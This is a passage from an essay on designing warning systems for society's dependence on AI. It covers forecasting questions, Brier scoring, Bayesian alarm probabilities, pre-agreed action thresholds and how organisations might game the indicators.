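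3. **Outage recovery.** Take the first outage of at least four hours that the translation agency's AI supplier reports on its status page in 2027. Two working days after it ends, will the agency still have more overdue orders than its average for the previous four weeks? *If no such outage happens by the end of November, the agency switches off all AI for four hours on a random working day in December.*
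4. **A lost fallback.** By the end of 2028, will the Federal Register, which publishes US federal rules, contain a final rule ending the requirement for airline pilots to practise certain manual manoeuvres in a simulator? *If no such rule appears, the answer is no.*

The 28% hiring threshold comes from extending the trend. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in the 11 months to June 2026, and two more years at that pace would add almost nine points. Forecasters therefore have to judge whether the gap will widen faster than it has so far. The substitute survey needs its own threshold because it shows a smaller gap than the payroll data.

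Missing data mean different things in these cases. US agencies have to publish their final rules, so if no rule has been published, none exists. Studies can go unpublished, perhaps because a hospital finds its results embarrassing, so counting missing studies as a "no" would treat a lack of evidence as good news. Voiding the question avoids that mistake but could hide a problem, so the system should also include a question on whether three such studies will be published at all.

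The agency could pass the outage question by switching to another AI supplier, so it should write a second version that counts only orders completed by translators working without any AI.

The simulator requirement will probably survive, so that question is a poor test of anyone's forecasting. A list of 20 such commitments would be a better test, and could include budgets for maintaining manual procedures, legal duties to keep a backup, and contracts with retired staff. If each has an independent 3% chance of disappearing in a given year, there is a 46% chance that at least one will disappear that year, but losing four in one year would be very hard to explain as luck. Decisions to end these commitments also have dates, whereas skill fades gradually. The closure of the Fogbank plant would have appeared on such a list years before anyone needed the material again.

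Once a question closes, scorers usually calculate the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Four questions are far too few to judge a forecaster. Even if someone correctly gives 50 independent events a 20% chance each, anywhere from 5 to 15 of them could easily happen.

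### Why nobody can score the main question

A forecast of whether society will pass the point of no return by 2040 could not be checked in 2040. Even if people agreed on a standard and a time limit for recovery, the answer would depend on what happened if society tried to reverse its dependence on AI. It might never try, and if it gave up after five years, someone could still argue that it needed six. Two forecasters who gave probabilities of 5% and 60% could therefore both keep claiming to be right.

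A conditional question can test forecasters on recovery itself. For example, if a regulator withdraws an AI system from at least ten hospitals for three months before 2030, will the hospitals' unaided detection rate return to its pre-AI level by the end of the third month? The question is void if no regulator does this, and most questions of this kind will be void.

Conditional forecasts don't necessarily show cause and effect. Suppose forecasters expect a profession to lose 10% of its unaided skill if it makes practice without AI compulsory, and 4% if it doesn't. This doesn't mean they think practice does harm, since professions will probably introduce it when their skills are already declining. The comparison would be much more informative if the profession chose at random which hospitals had to make their staff practise.

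A panel can also settle a vague question by vote. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for AGI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects that agreement in 2050. Together, the two answers give about a 40% chance by 2050, so quoting the date without its condition overstates the forecast by implying a 50% chance.

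A panel could vote on whether a profession could still work without AI. The score would measure opinion, and panellists who use AI all day may be poor judges of how they would do without it.

Such questions also need careful wording. An early LEAP survey asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. Someone could expect 30% of panellists to pick "rapid" and still be certain that more would pick another scenario, so the 30% is not a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute changed its report after readers pointed out a mistake of this kind, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

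Some existing forecasting questions come close to measuring dependence. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would make Americans better or worse at various things over the next 20 years. For making difficult decisions, 58% of experts expected an improvement, while the public was split, with 37% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. But someone can be better at decisions with AI and worse without it, and the summary of results doesn't separate the two. A question about dependence would specify that people are deciding without AI and name the test used to assess them. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports another wave of the institute's panel, covers hiring at technology companies. Those forecasts could provide some evidence about training if they separated junior posts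 from senior ones.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 professions will lose the ability to return to adequate unaided work within five years. Before looking at any evidence, an observer would give each profession a 5% chance. An indicator goes off in 70% of the professions that are heading for this loss and 20% of those that aren't. That makes 35 true alarms and 190 false ones, so the chance that a profession with an alarm is really in trouble is

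(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.035 / 0.225 ≈ 16%

A second indicator with the same error rates may add a lot or nothing, depending on how far it overlaps with the first:

| Evidence | Probability of trouble |
|---|---|
| One indicator, silent | 2% |
| One indicator, alarm | 16% |
| Two independent indicators, one alarm and one silent | 6% |
| Two independent indicators, both alarms | 39% |
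| Two partly overlapping indicators, both alarms | 21% |
| Two indicators that always move together, both alarms | 16% |

The indicators are independent here if, among professions in trouble, an alarm from one doesn't make an alarm from the other more likely, and the same is true among safe professions. In the partly overlapping case, when one alarm goes off, the other also goes off in 85% of professions in trouble and 60% of safe ones.

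The payroll gap and the ratio of juniors to seniors both depend on hiring, so a recession could trigger both. A test of unaided skill and a record of outages have less in common. Someone who already has three hiring statistics would probably learn more from one skill test than from a fourth hiring statistic.

Frequent checks can also make an alarm less informative. If the 20% false-alarm rate applies independently every year, about two-thirds of safe professions will have at least one alarm within five years. An alarm at some point in those years therefore raises the probability of trouble only from 5% to about 7%. A system that checks often needs a stricter threshold or a rule requiring two alarms in a row.

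The 70% and 20% are the hardest numbers to justify. No profession has yet collapsed in this way because of AI, so the system's designers would have to borrow error rates from other cases. The false-alarm rate for an ageing workforce could be high, since people warned about the COBOL workforce for about twenty years without a general collapse. Designers should publish results for a range of assumptions. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, for example, a single alarm would mean a 27% chance of trouble.

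### How forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take years, and that it had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

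Forecasts of AI use were closer to the outcome. Most forecasters expected it to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd adds that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now.

An older tournament, held in 2022, shows a similar pattern. Its 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field gave them 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

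Moving every date earlier would therefore be a mistake. *AI 2027* described a scenario of very fast progress, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The clearest recent forecasting error concerns what AI can do, but dependence also requires firms to buy AI, reorganise around it and stop training people, and those changes may well come more slowly than advances in AI's capabilities.

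Thresholds should probably tie action to an event rather than to its expected date. Suppose a regulator expects AI to take over most trainee work in 2030 and plans to fund new training places in 2029. If AI gets there in 2027, the money will come two years late. A rule that releases the money within three months of AI passing a stated test would work in either case. Forecasters should also check whether a quantity is growing by a constant amount or doubling. If AI's share of tasks rises from 3% to 6% in a year, it will reach 12% in two more years if it keeps growing by the same amount, but in one if it doubles again.

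Forecasts about AI's abilities also go out of date quickly. In the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, participants predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours, and all three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. If a forecast depends on AI's abilities, a warning system should therefore revise it every month and after each major release. Annual skill tests and counts of trainees don't need such frequent updates, since most monthly changes in them would be noise.

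Simple forecasting rules are hard to beat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat one rule that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's but still showed no advantage over extending the trend. A warning system should publish both rules' forecasts beside its own. If its experts can't beat them after a few years, the system could save money by using the trend until somebody has specific evidence that the trend is about to break.

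Good scores on short-term questions don't make someone's long-term views reliable either. In the same tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about humanity's long-term risks. A forecaster who accurately predicts next year's hiring gap deserves some trust about hiring, but not about whether a society could reverse its dependence on AI in 2045. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, however, describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

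AI can now do much of the updating. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, so designers need to select bots by their record. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also thinks AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters. But a warning system that relied entirely on bots would stop working in the emergency it was built for, so some of its staff should keep making forecasts without AI.

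### Deciding in advance what to do

After an alarm, anyone who would have to pay for a response has a reason to find fault with the indicator. Organisations can avoid some of this argument by agreeing beforehand which probability will trigger which action. If an action would prevent the whole loss, it is worth taking when

probability of trouble > cost of the action / loss it would prevent

Take a profession that would suffer a loss of £100 million if it could no longer work without AI:

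| Action | Cost | Take it above |
|---|---|---|
| Keep manuals, old equipment and retired staff on call | £1 million | 1% |
| Fund practice time and training places | £10 million | 10% |
| Keep AI out of a fifth of the work | £30 million | 30% |

At a starting probability of 5%, the profession should keep its manuals and retired staff without waiting for an alarm. One alarm raises the probability to 16%, which justifies paying for practice and training. Two independent alarms raise it to 39%, which justifies restricting AI. Two alarms that always move together provide no more evidence than one, so they don't justify restrictions. If each action would prevent only half of the loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles, and a single alarm no longer justifies the training.

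Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Suppose one alarm has gone off, a result from an independent indicator is due in a year, and the £10 million training programme would prevent the whole loss if it started now. Waiting costs about £7.4 million on average, compared with £10 million for starting now, because the profession usually avoids paying for training it doesn't need, though it sometimes misses real trouble. This excludes any damage from the year's delay when the trouble is real. Waiting is cheaper only if that damage would be less than about £23 million. It could be much greater if new experts take ten years to train and the last teachers are about to retire.

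A commitment made in advance is weak if the party it burdens can also cancel it. IMD reports that in early 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy on safety standards for increasingly capable models with a more flexible one whose commitments are not binding. For AI dependence, a regulator or a group of professions would be better placed than a single employer to keep the action levels in force. Before any indicator triggers an alarm, that body should also set a date for reviewing the levels.

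A warning that works can look like a false alarm. If it leads a government to fund 1,000 training places and the profession recovers, the forecast of trouble will score badly. To avoid this, forecasters can give separate probabilities of trouble with and without new funding. Scorers then count only the forecast whose condition was met.

### When people game the indicators

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Companies would have the same incentive to game any indicator that could trigger such a limit. An employer that must do a fifth of its work without AI could choose the easiest fifth. It could also relabel experienced recruits as juniors or coach staff for the annual test. A supplier could report "degraded performance" on its status page when customers can hardly use the service.

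People might also exaggerate the danger. Members of a profession that wants public money or protection from AI competition have a reason to do badly on a test taken without AI. Paying them for correct answers would reduce that temptation only if the payment were worth more to them than the protection.

Even moderate gaming makes an indicator much less informative. If organisations in trouble suppress half of their alarms, the indicator goes off in 35% of true cases instead of 70%, and the chance of trouble after an alarm is only 8%. Without an alarm, the chance is 4%, barely below the 5% that the observer started with. If safe professions instead fake enough alarms to raise the false-alarm rate from 20% to 40%, the chance of trouble after an alarm is also only 8%.

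The tester should therefore be independent of the employer and choose the people and tasks at random. Indicators that organisations report themselves, such as outage logs, need occasional checks against another record, such as customer complaints.

The system should also keep at least one measurement that has no consequences for the people who supply it. Researchers could run a small, confidential skill test alongside the official one and publish only national results. If official scores stayed at 85 while confidential ones fell from 84 to 76, people would probably be gaming the official test, and the regulator could replace it before relying on it for a decision.
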